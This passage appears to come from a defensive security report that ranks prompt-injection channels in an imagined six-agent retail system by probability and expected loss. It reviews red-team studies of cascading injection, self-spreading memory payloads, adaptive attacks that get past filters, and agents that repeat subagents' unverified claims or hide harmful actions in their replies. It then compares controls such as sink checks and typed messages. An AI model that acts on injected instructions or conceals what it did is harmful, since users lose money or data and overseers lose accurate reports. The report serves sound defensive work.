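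Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, automates part of this work. Its "toxic flow analysis" maps the possible sequences of tool calls, labels each tool by how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out, then looks for dangerous sequences. It can also use data from monitoring a live system. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) called it a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths, but rated it "Assess". Thoughtworks had seen similar risks in agent skills, packages of instructions that people download to extend an agent.

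### Three paths with invented probabilities

A path on the graph means that an attack is possible. To estimate how likely it is, the team multiplies the probabilities of each step, given that the previous step succeeded. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, and the email and payments agents are assumed to carry out every order.

| Path | What has to happen | Calculation | Result |
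|---|---|---|---|
| Chat to router to payments | The chat agent reports a false claim, and the router orders a payment because of it | 0.02 × 0.30 | 0.6% per conversation |
| Web to router to outgoing email | The web research agent reads a planted page and passes on its request, and the router orders the email | 0.05 × 0.30 | 1.5% per research task |
| Email to shared memory | The email agent accepts a false claim, and its stored summary keeps the details intact | 0.03 × 0.50 | 1.5% per email |

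The third path has only reached the store so far. Suppose each later task that reads the entry has a 0.05 chance of acting on it. With one reading, the total is 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.075%. With 20 readings, the chance that at least one task acts on it is:

0.015 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 0.015 × 0.64 ≈ 0.96%

The stored payload is therefore about 13 times as likely to cause harm as one that only a single task reads. All 20 tasks depend on whether the same email got into memory, so treating them as 20 independent attacks, each with a 0.075% chance of causing harm, gives a total that is too high (1.49%). However many tasks read the entry, the total can't exceed the 1.5% chance that the email got into memory.

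The results also have different units. An attacker can open many chats but can't make the retailer start a research task, so the web path isn't necessarily the bigger risk. The ranking accounts for repeated attempts and the size of each loss.

### How these estimates go wrong

The second probability in each path is easy to underestimate. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a chain in which an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original source. The five aggregators tested, from three laboratories, repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases where the attacker had fooled the worker. If the retailer's router passed on errors at that rate, its probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.99, and the probabilities of the first two paths would rise to about 2% and 5%. Repeating a wrong conclusion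 is easier than ordering a payment, so 0.99 may be too high for the router. The aggregators made no such errors when the researchers also gave them the source.

A team also can't estimate the router's probability by typing the payload directly into it. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that resisted a malicious request injected directly complied when the same request came from another agent. The test has to use reports from the retailer's own agents.

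The graph's shape doesn't supply the missing numbers either. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one attack on systems with the same connections but different roles for the agents. It succeeded almost every time with some roles and largely failed with others. The main tests used models as old as GPT-4o and an attacker who could rewrite an agent's role or messages, which is more than the retailer's attacker can do. But the results still show that the same arrow can carry very different risks depending on the agents' roles.

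The 20 later tasks may not be independent either. If the same model reads the same entry for similar tasks, it may act on it nearly every time or almost never. In the extreme case, all 20 tasks have the same outcome and the total falls back to 0.075%. The total could also rise, because after one fraudulent payment the router's own summary makes the account look genuine, and the next task is more likely to use it.

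### Agent Cascading Injection

Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, define a formal version of such paths, which they call Agent Cascading Injection. An attack starts at one compromised agent and spreads to agents that trust its output. The probability that agent j becomes compromised is:

P(j) = 1 − ∏ (1 − cᵢ · pᵢⱼ)

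The product covers every agent i whose messages j trusts. Here cᵢ is 1 if agent i is compromised and 0 if not, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that j accepts a malicious message from i. If two compromised agents report to the router and each has a 30% chance of misleading it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

Unlike simple multiplication, this formula can handle several routes into one agent, but it assumes that the routes work independently. Two reports based on the same email may fail together, or the second may look like confirmation of the first. Independence matters most when one agent checks another. If an attack fools a worker 10% of the time and a checker 10% of the time, the chance of fooling both is 1% if the two are independent. Sharma and colleagues point out that an attacker can design one payload for both, so that the worker proposes the harmful action and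 the checker approves it. The chance of fooling both could then be as high as 10%.

The paper also proposes measuring an attack's "blast radius", the number of agents it compromises. This would be a poor measure of harm for the retailer. A false refund claim can cause a loss by passing through three agents, none of which has to do anything unusual, while a pointless slogan could spread to all six without causing a loss. The paper proposes a benchmark but reports no experiments, so it gives no values for pᵢⱼ.

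### When a payload that copies itself spreads

Sharma and colleagues give the same threshold as for the email worm: an attack can snowball if each compromised agent infects more than one other on average. In a system with only six agents, it is more useful to count copies of the payload in memory. Each time the router reads a copy, it may repeat the payload in the summary it saves afterwards. The average number of new copies from each existing one is:

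R = readings per copy × chance that a reading makes a new copy

Suppose that chance is 0.04, another invented figure. R then reaches 1, the threshold for sustained spread, at 25 readings per copy. If the router reads each copy 20 times, R is 0.8 and the spread dies out after an average of five copies, including the first. If it reads each copy 50 times, R is 2.0 and the number of copies tends to double with each generation.

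The number of readings depends on how long an entry lasts. At five readings a week, a copy has been read 20 times after four weeks and 50 times after ten. The retailer never deletes entries automatically, so a payload that looks harmless in a one-week test could spread over a few months.

The calculation assumes that every copy is as effective as the first and is read as often. But if the router reads only the five closest matches, ten copies of one claim have to share those five places, which slows the growth. Copies may also change as agents reword them, as the mind viruses did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likens the mind viruses to computer viruses that rewrite themselves. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports Lee and Tiwari's finding that infections among agents can follow epidemic patterns, but this doesn't give a value of R for any real system.

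Chance also matters when there are few copies. Even with R at 2.0, a spread starting from one copy would die out about one time in five if the 50 readings were independent.

### Multi-stage attacks on record

*The Promptware Kill Chain* provides a check on whether long paths occur outside invented examples. It divides an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the payload enters the model's context.
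2. Privilege escalation: it gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: it uses the model to find out what the system contains.
4. Persistence: it survives in memory or in data that the system retrieves later.
5. Command and control: it fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: it reaches other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: it does the harm.

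An attack can skip stages. The retailer's chat path needs only the first, sixth and seventh, because the agents already issue refunds. The supplier's email adds persistence.

The study's 36 cases date from February 2023 to January 2026:

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Persistence | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

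The paper's totals are inconsistent. The case-by-case list gives 22 attacks with at least four stages, while the abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15. No attack went beyond five stages. One passage also gives six cases of persistence in 2024, but the list has five.

Multi-stage attacks are therefore well documented. Six of the 36 cases combine persistence with lateral movement, as the supplier's email does. The rise over time is weaker evidence because the study chose prominent cases, and most of them came from researchers, who had more capable agents to attack each year.

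An attack can also go through several stages without passing between agents. EchoLeak has four stages in this scheme but involved a single assistant. The list describes only one case of lateral movement as "cross-agent", Lee and Tiwari's laboratory demonstration. By the study's account, the first case with a real financial loss involved three stages and one agent. In a public game in November 2024, a player persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

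## How to rank the channels by risk

The trace found a path from nearly every outside source to nearly every sink, so the retailer's team can't rank the channels by whether a path exists. The path probabilities aren't enough to rank them either, because they leave out how often attackers try and how much the retailer would lose from a successful attack.

### Four quantities for each path

For each path, the team should estimate four things and write them down separately:

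1. how often attackers try it
2. how often a try succeeds
3. which sinks it reaches
4. what one success costs

Logs give a rough count of attempted attacks, which will be too low because it leaves out any that nobody recognised. Tests give the success rates, and the trace identifies the sinks. The cost of a successful attack is usually more than the money that leaves the account. If customers' details leak, for example, the retailer also has to pay for an investigation and inform the customers.

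A single label such as "high" or "medium" doesn't show whether attackers use a channel every day or whether one successful attack would be ruinous, and the team might respond to those two problems quite differently.

Multiplying the quantities gives an expected loss per month:

expected loss = n × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …)

Here n is the number of tries per month. For each sink that the channel can reach, p is the chance that one try causes harm there, and L is the cost of that harm.

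### The retailer's ranking

The chances of success per try below are those calculated for the three paths in the trace. The numbers of tries per month and the losses are also invented. For the web path, each research task on a targeted subject counts as one try. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Path | Tries per month | Chance per try | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
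|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat to router to payments | 100 | 0.6% | 45% | 0.60 | $200 | $120 |
| Web to router to outgoing email | 10 | 1.5% | 14% | 0.15 | $50,000 | $7,500 |
| Email to shared memory to payments | 30 | 0.96% | 25% | 0.29 | $5,000 | $1,440 |

The web path ranks first because its expected loss is about five times that of the email path and 60 times that of the chat path. Attackers succeed most often through chat, but a false refund costs $200, while an attack through the web path can send a customer list to a stranger. Ranking the paths by the number of successful attacks would put the web last.

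### What would change the order

Because the inputs are guesses, the team should check how wrong each one would have to be to change the ranking. The email path would be as risky as the web path at about 156 malicious emails a month, or if a leak cost $9,600 instead of $50,000. The chat path would need 6,250 conversations a month to reach the same level, which is far too many for a person to type but feasible for a script.

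Some errors affect the ranking less because several paths share them. For example, if the router passed on false claims more often than the assumed 30%, the expected losses from chat and the web would rise by the same factor, so their order would not change.

The table also covers only one sink for each channel. Chat looks low-risk because the table includes only its refund losses, but in the trace, text from chat can reach outgoing email as well as payments. If one conversation had even a 0.15% chance of causing the same $50,000 leak, chat would be as risky as the web path. The team therefore has to add up each channel's losses across every sink before ranking the channels.

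The loss per success is also easy to underestimate. An attacker who finds wording that gets a refund will probably use it again. If an attacker had a 45% chance of finding such wording and could collect about 80 refunds before anyone noticed, the retailer's expected loss would be the same as from the web path. In an unsupervised system, the number of repeats depends on how soon someone looks at the accounts.

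A guess at a success rate could easily be ten times too high or too low. If the web figure were ten times too high, the web path's expected loss would be $750, and it would rank below email. The team should therefore treat both as urgent until it has tested them, and put little weight on their exact order.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

A hundred tries with an average chance of 0.6% produce 0.6 successes on average, whether or not the tries are independent, so the expected loss is the same either way. The 45% chance of at least one success is correct only if the tries are independent. As with the 20 readings of a memory entry, it would fall to the chance for a single try, 0.6%, if all 100 tries had the same outcome.

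Developers' system cards, which report a model's test results, contain data that can test this assumption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the AI security testing company Gray Swan. Shade refines its payloads over repeated attempts. In one test, the model operated a graphical interface by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. When the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200.

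If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6% within eight attempts, and success would be almost certain within 200. Attacks on the same model in coding had a 0% success rate, whether there was one attempt or 200, so a single "attack rate for Opus 4.6" would mean very little.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) shows why repeated attempts add less than expected. The attacker made 2,800 attempts on a graphical interface across 14 scenarios, and about 15 of them (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of them.

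An older result comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The last column below gives what independent attempts would have produced:

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success after repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
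| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 7% after 200 | 66% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% after 200 | 67% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The formula overestimates in every row. For Opus 4.5, it is fairly close after 10 attempts but much too high after 100. This suggests that the retailer's 14% for ten research tasks is a better estimate than its 45% for 100 chats, if the chances per try are right.

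Persistence can still help an attacker, who can learn from replies and raise the chance of success with each try. The formula doesn't account for this, but Shade also refined its attacks, and its results still fell well short of the formula's predictions. Operators need to know whether their own system resembles the one scenario that was compromised or the 13 that weren't, and they can't tell that from a published average.

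### Fourteen attack routes into one six-agent system

The team would ideally take the success rates from a study that tested many channels on the same system. Paul and Nandy (2026) come closest in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. They built a system for analysing financial documents, with an orchestrator and five other agents that retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. They assume, as this report does, that the attacker controls content that at least one agent reads but does not control the agents themselves.

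The tests covered 14 attack routes, with 50 payloads for each. Two researchers wrote the first payloads, used templates to produce variants, and reworked the ones that failed in early rounds. An attempt counted as a success if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. The agents had instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

| Category | Routes and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
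| Tool outputs | Poisoned document 48%; response from an outside service 44%; poisoned tool description 42%; altered output format 38% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Instruction in another agent's output 36%; imitation of a system message 34%; overlong message that pushes out the receiver's instructions 28%; request outside the normal chain of delegation 26% | 31% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | Task sent to the wrong agent 32%; corrupted combination of results 28%; workflow kept from ending 24% | 28% |
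| User input | Overriding the orchestrator's instructions 22%; imitation of a system message 18%; changing the task midway 16% | 19% |

On these figures, an attack is more than twice as likely to succeed in text that agents fetch as in text that a user types. The user's input box, the most obvious entry point, had the lowest success rate of the four channels.

The rates are out of date because the models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all date from 2024. Paul and Nandy also reported only the highest of the three models' rates for each route, which raises the figure by chance even if the models are equally vulnerable. With 50 payloads and a true rate of 40%, this could add about six points.

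Fifty payloads also leave a wide margin of error, about 14 points either way for the poisoned documents. The gap between tool outputs and inter-agent messages is probably real, since each average is based on 200 payloads. The three-point gap between inter-agent messages and orchestrator manipulation could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem for a ranking is that the categories have different starting points. A poisoned document comes from outside, but the test of instructions in another agent's output starts with an agent that the attacker has already compromised. An outsider would have to succeed at both steps. If the steps are independent, multiplying the two average success rates gives a chance of 0.43 × 0.31, or about 13%. The 31% should therefore be treated as the success rate of one step in an attack path, not of a separate channel.

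Paul and Nandy also found four of the six agents vulnerable to at least one attack, but only those four are named as targets. The other two, the compliance and output agents, could have been targeted only through the two routes that target "any" agent, so the result may partly reflect which agents the researchers attacked. Their claim that orchestrator manipulation does the most damage per successful attack is plausible, since the orchestrator directs the other agents, but they didn't measure damage.

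### The Gray Swan competition

A public competition provides far more data on newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Participants wrote the text for one place in a scenario, such as a marketing email, a product review or a code comment. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give a final reply that hid what had happened.

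Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 was vulnerable in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Agents that called tools for work such as email, shopping and finance had the highest rate (4.82%), followed by agents using graphical interfaces (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). The order varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on graphical interfaces (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%), and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%).

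These rates understate the risk to an unsupervised system in one respect. The competition rejected an attack if the agent's reply revealed it, but at the retailer nobody reads the reply before the payment goes out. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so 1% to 3% of the time.

In other respects the rates are too high. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. A stranger who emails the retailer knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who send another message after seeing the agent's answer, as customers do in chat.

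The success rate also depends on whether it counts every attempt or only submitted attacks. Participants could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging. About 13% of the 67,634 submitted attacks succeeded, four times the rate per attempt. An attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the system resembles the participants who submitted only their best attempts.

An attacker doesn't need to rehearse on the same model the retailer uses. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker could therefore make thousands of attempts elsewhere and send the retailer only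 one email, so the retailer can't conclude that the risk is small because its logs show few attempts.

Models' scores on a hard science test were only weakly related to their robustness in the competition, and that relationship could have been due to chance. So a team can't assume that the most capable model is the safest one to read its email.

### What the system cards report by surface

The models in the competition have since had successors, so the system cards give a better idea of current rates. The card for Opus 5 separates results by "surface", meaning the kind of environment in which the agent works. These are the rates with extended thinking and without additional safeguards:

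| Model | Coding: attempts that succeeded | Coding: scenarios breached | Graphical interface: attempts | Graphical interface: scenarios | Browser: attempts | Browser: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
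| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |

Three of the four models were most vulnerable in the browser, but Sonnet 5 was most vulnerable in a graphical interface. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were about equally robust in coding but differed greatly in the browser. The team therefore needs the rate for its own model on its own surface.

The columns are not quite comparable. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario in coding and on graphical interfaces. Professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them, wrote the browser attacks and had 10 attempts per scenario. Some of the gap between browser and coding may reflect better attackers. The browser test also used only environments in which the model was certain to see the attack, so for the retailer's web path, the team would have to multiply such a rate by the chance that the research agent finds the planted page.

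Several developers use a Gray Swan benchmark that mixes coding, graphical interfaces and tool use. On a set of 1,130 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 8.5% for Astra after 15 attempts, but on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. The larger set was probably harder, since attackers succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol on it. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its own models without them. These results show that Astra is much more robust than Sol, but not how it compares with Opus 5.

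VentureBeat compared what four laboratories had disclosed by May and found that no two disclosures were alike. Anthropic covered four surfaces, and OpenAI published one score for attacks it already knew about. Google claimed better resistance without giving a number, and Meta tested its protective software on a public benchmark. VentureBeat recommends treating a surface as untested if the vendor has not published a rate for it.

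In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in which a user tried to override higher-priority instructions and 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, so the second kind succeeded about 20 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for the previous generation. Paul and Nandy also found outside content more dangerous than user input, using much older models, so the order seems more likely to hold across models than any of the rates.

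We have much less information about messages between agents. OpenAI placed instructions to act improperly on a simulated message board and let agents find them while browsing. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, while Astra sometimes used the board but never followed them. However, the board held messages from unknown outside agents, whereas the retailer's router reads reports from agents it is supposed to trust. OpenAI notes that its measurements don't cover communication between agents working for the same user in the same software.

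Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft of the alignment section of the Opus 5 card. The review flagged thin coverage of multi-agent settings and preliminary signs that Opus 5 can repeat its subagents' claims to users without verifying them. For a router, repeating unverified claims could matter more than any of the rates in the table. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and plans to examine multi-agent settings in future.

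### Whether browser injection is nearly solved

With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in all 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the result depends on those safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) covers the same system card under a more cautious headline.

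The zero is mostly due to the safeguards, called auto mode, which check incoming data for instructions and block dangerous outgoing actions. Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode, but attackers breached 71 of its 129 scenarios without it. A retailer that builds its own agent on the bare model doesn't get this protection automatically. VentureBeat noted that the previous model's product safeguards didn't come with the developer API either. The retailer should start from 3.70% until it has built and tested equivalent safeguards.

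A perfect score on 129 scenarios doesn't rule out vulnerabilities. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent might face, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of vulnerable situations would be 2.3%. The true share could be higher, because the scenarios aren't a random sample and a real attacker may make more than ten attempts.

The history of these tests is a better reason for caution. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking once had a 0% success rate on Anthropic's test for graphical interfaces. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model 28.0% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. A 0% success rate can therefore mean that the test misses the weaknesses that remain. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It had not yet started its public bug bounty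 for Opus 5 when it published the card.

The Gray Swan benchmark has this weakness too. It consists of attacks that people devised against earlier models, and nobody adapts them to the newest one. Developers can also train later models to resist similar attacks. The browser scenarios are better in this respect, because Anthropic keeps them out of training.

Finally, all these tests count harmful actions that follow from planted instructions, so they don't cover false claims such as an invented durability score or a forged author name.

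When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it said prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". The drop from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 is a large improvement, and auto mode reduces the risk further. This is good evidence that instructions on web pages have become much less dangerous to one company's browser products, but it doesn't justify moving web content to the bottom of the retailer's list.

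### Which channels come first

For most systems like the retailer's, fetched web content and tool outputs should start at the top. They are more dangerous than direct user input in tests that compare them, one page can reach many agents, and the attacker doesn't need an account. This ranking holds as long as the agent's reports can lead to a sink where an attack would do serious harm. The same channels would rank much lower for a research agent that has no private data, can't take actions, and only sends summaries to a person, even if attacks succeeded just as often.

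Chat moves to the top of the ranking if attackers can automate their messages and repeat a successful attack unnoticed, or if those messages can affect more than small refunds. Direct attacks have the lowest success rates in these tests, but chat gives an attacker the most tries and the most feedback.

Email ranks highest for risk in a system that receives a lot of it and saves what it reads. Volume and memory together matter more than either alone, because one accepted claim can affect every later task that retrieves it. The same emails would be far less dangerous if the retailer kept no memory and paid suppliers only at account numbers already on file.

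A poisoned tool description can rank high even if nobody has ever tried one. If there is one attempt in ten years, with a 40% chance of success and a loss of $1 million, the expected loss is about $3,300 a month, more than twice that of the email path. The estimate is hardly more than a guess for such rare events, so the team should also consider whether the retailer could survive the loss.

Messages between agents shouldn't have their own place in a ranking of entry points. If the team finds that the router trusts almost all its input, that is a reason to rank every path through the router as riskier.

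The evidence is thinnest for email, chat and memory, which make up most of the retailer's exposure. The Gray Swan competition included email scenarios but counted them under tool use, so it gives no separate rate for email. Tests of direct attacks measure whether a user can override a model's instructions, not how often a chat agent accepts a customer's false claim and reports it to another agent. For memory, the rates Dash and colleagues measured differed widely between two agent systems and don't cover memory shared by many customers. Neither the system cards nor the competition reports a rate for attacks that enter in one session and do harm in another.

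Nobody has good figures for how often attackers attack each channel. Khodayari and colleagues counted planted instructions across the web in general, which doesn't give a rate for any one system's channels, so a team has to rely on its own incomplete logs.

A missing figure should go into the calculation as a range, since leaving it out is the same as entering zero. For the retailer's email path, the least certain number is the 5% chance that a task acts on a planted memory entry. At 0.5%, the expected monthly loss would be about $215. At 50%, it would be about $2,250, the limit set by how many payloads get into memory. The email path stays below the web path at either value. The team would therefore learn more from testing how often a false claim gets into memory, since doubling that rate doubles the loss.

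## Where to place controls and how to test them

The retailer ranks the web path first, then email, then chat. The team can block a path where the text enters the system, where one agent passes it to another, where it is stored, or at the sink.

| Position | Example | What has to be true for it to work | Cost | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A filter on the mailbox that looks for planted instructions | Attacks look different from ordinary email | Lost genuine messages | Often not at all, since the email looked normal |
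| Between agents | Reports with fixed fields in place of free text | The payload doesn't fit the fields | The router loses anything that no field covers | Odd values, such as a sentence in a name field |
| Store | A label on each memory entry that lists its outside sources | The software adds the label at every write and checks it later | The router can't act on some true entries | Entries with no source |
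| Sink | A payment tool that pays only accounts in a supplier file | No agent can change the file | Staff have to confirm each new account | A wrong payment in the accounts |

A control near the entry protects everything further along the path, but it usually has to assess wording that the attacker chose. A check at a sink can compare exact values with a record, but it protects only that sink. The retailer should start with the sinks where a mistake would do the most harm, then add earlier controls so that it relies less on the sink checks.

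### Filters and attackers who adapt

Filters are popular because a team can add one without changing its agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including four filters, against adaptive attackers, who change an attack after seeing how the defence responds. In the automated attacks, a program wrote candidate texts, tried them, scored the results and revised the texts. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

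The filters Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through over 90% of the attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. One successful attack looked like a company rule about record-keeping. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of ordinary email.

Written warnings and markers did no better. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and Spotlighting marks which text to trust. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

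These attackers saw each filter's verdict and confidence score after every try, which a stranger emailing the retailer wouldn't. But an attacker who knows which filter the retailer uses may be able to practise on a copy. Adding more filters doesn't solve the problem, because Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of them, and filters have little to detect in text that reads like normal business prose.

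Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tries to prove that no filter that judges memory entries only by their content can guarantee safety, since an attacker can always write a fluent false claim on the right topic. The proof is loose, because a filter that rejected everything would be safe, but the claim is more convincing if it is limited to useful filters. In Sharma's test, a filter that looked for suspicious keywords and unusual text failed against false policy entries written to avoid it in all 15 scenarios.

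Filters are still worth having against careless attackers. Khodayari and colleagues found that a few templates account for most injections on the public web. A filter can learn to recognise them. The team should check what the filter does with a flagged email, because if it discards the whole message, the agent also loses any genuine order or invoice in it.

### Permissions and checks at the sink

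Permissions should limit each agent to the tools its job requires, and software outside the model should enforce them. Paul and Nandy enforced permissions at the gateway through which their six agents called tools, and this stopped every attempt they observed to use a tool outside an agent's role. But attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%, because an agent can do harm with tools it needs, such as the payment tool used by the retailer's payments agent.

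The payment tool therefore needs its own check. Before it pays a supplier, ordinary code can confirm that the account number is in the supplier file and that the amount matches an open invoice. A new account goes into the file only after an employee has called the supplier on a number the retailer already had. These checks prevent payment to the fake supplier even if every agent treats its email as genuine. The retailer can no longer fully automate changes of bank account, but nobody has to approve individual payments.

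The check works only if the record is accurate. If the records agent can edit the supplier file, an attacker can change the file first and then pass the check. Even with an accurate record, the check can miss a false claim. A customer who lies about a broken kettle may request the right amount on a real order, so the tool also needs a limit on refunds per customer.

An SC Media article from the security company Sophos describes a stricter design called a sealed tool. A separate process holds the password, builds the request in a fixed format and contacts only approved addresses. The agent can choose the tool and fill in its values, but it can't write the network request. Sophos found no single project that provides the whole design.

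### Typed messages and isolated contexts

A typed message has named fields, each with a permitted kind of value. In Wen and colleagues' system, the workers that read outside data in separate contexts can return only typed messages. The main agent must declare the fields before a worker reads anything, so a malicious page can't make it accept more. If a worker tries to use a tool that could change something, a checking model receives the user's request and the list of tool calls, but none of the outside text.

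They compared this design, AgentSys, with other defences on AgentDojo, using the old model GPT-4o-mini and a fixed attack:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0.85% | 43.33% |
| Progent, a set of rules for each tool call | 7.17% | 63.42% |
| CaMeL, which plans before it reads outside data | 0% | 29.97% |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |

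PIGuard's attack success rate of 0.85% probably overstates its protection, because Nasr and colleagues reached 71% with adaptive attacks, although their test setup was different. When Wen and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on AgentSys, the success rate rose only to 2.06%. It reached 6.94% in the banking tasks, which is the more relevant figure for a payments agent. AgentSys also used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

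Separate contexts provided most of the protection against attacks. Without the checking model and a step that removes suspicious text, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time, but the agent completed only 56.10% of its ordinary tasks.

A text field, such as a person's name, can still carry a payload. The main agent's software also accepts any reply that is valid JSON, even if it doesn't fit the declared fields. The retailer's code should therefore reject a price that isn't a number, a supplier name of 300 characters, or an undeclared field.

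Fixed fields suit the web path, where the attack depends on the router receiving a request to email customers' details somewhere. They do little to protect the email path, because a field for account numbers can still hold a false one.

### Planning before reading untrusted data

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model writes the plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values the plan needs. Software then checks each action against a policy. An instruction in an email can't add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the email.

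Estimates of the lost usefulness vary a lot. In Wen and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss with Qwen3-4B, from 61.86% to 57.73%, while fixed attacks succeeded 1.71% of the time on average. The studies used different models, and neither result predicts how the retailer's own tasks would be affected. A refund is easy to plan because it follows the same few steps each time, but web research is harder because the next search depends on what the last page contained.

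CaMeL assumes that a trusted user supplies the request, but most of the tasks for the retailer's router start with a report about a stranger's message. If the router planned from that report, the stranger would influence the plan. Developers would instead have to write a set of permitted workflows, and the router could use the report only to select one and fill in its values. Those values would still need checking, because the report could supply the wrong account for a payment.

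Paul and Nandy point out a similar gap in the design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed in 2025, which aim for provable resistance to prompt injection. The patterns isolate a single agent from untrusted data but don't cover what happens when that agent's output becomes another agent's trusted input. SC Media reported that no mainstream agent software had yet adopted CaMeL or the related Dual LLM pattern.

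### Provenance labels that survive a summary

The email agent's summary loses the sender's address because a model decides what to include. A provenance label avoids this if the software attaches it without relying on the model. Whenever an agent writes something, the software labels it with every outside source that was in the agent's context. The next agent's output gets those labels, plus labels for any new outside sources in its context. This is the tracing algorithm from earlier, applied to real messages while the system runs.

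A sink can then enforce a rule such as "never pay an account number labelled 'email' unless it is in the supplier file". Wen and colleagues name two research systems, F-Secure and RTBAS, that use labels to block privileged actions triggered by outside data.

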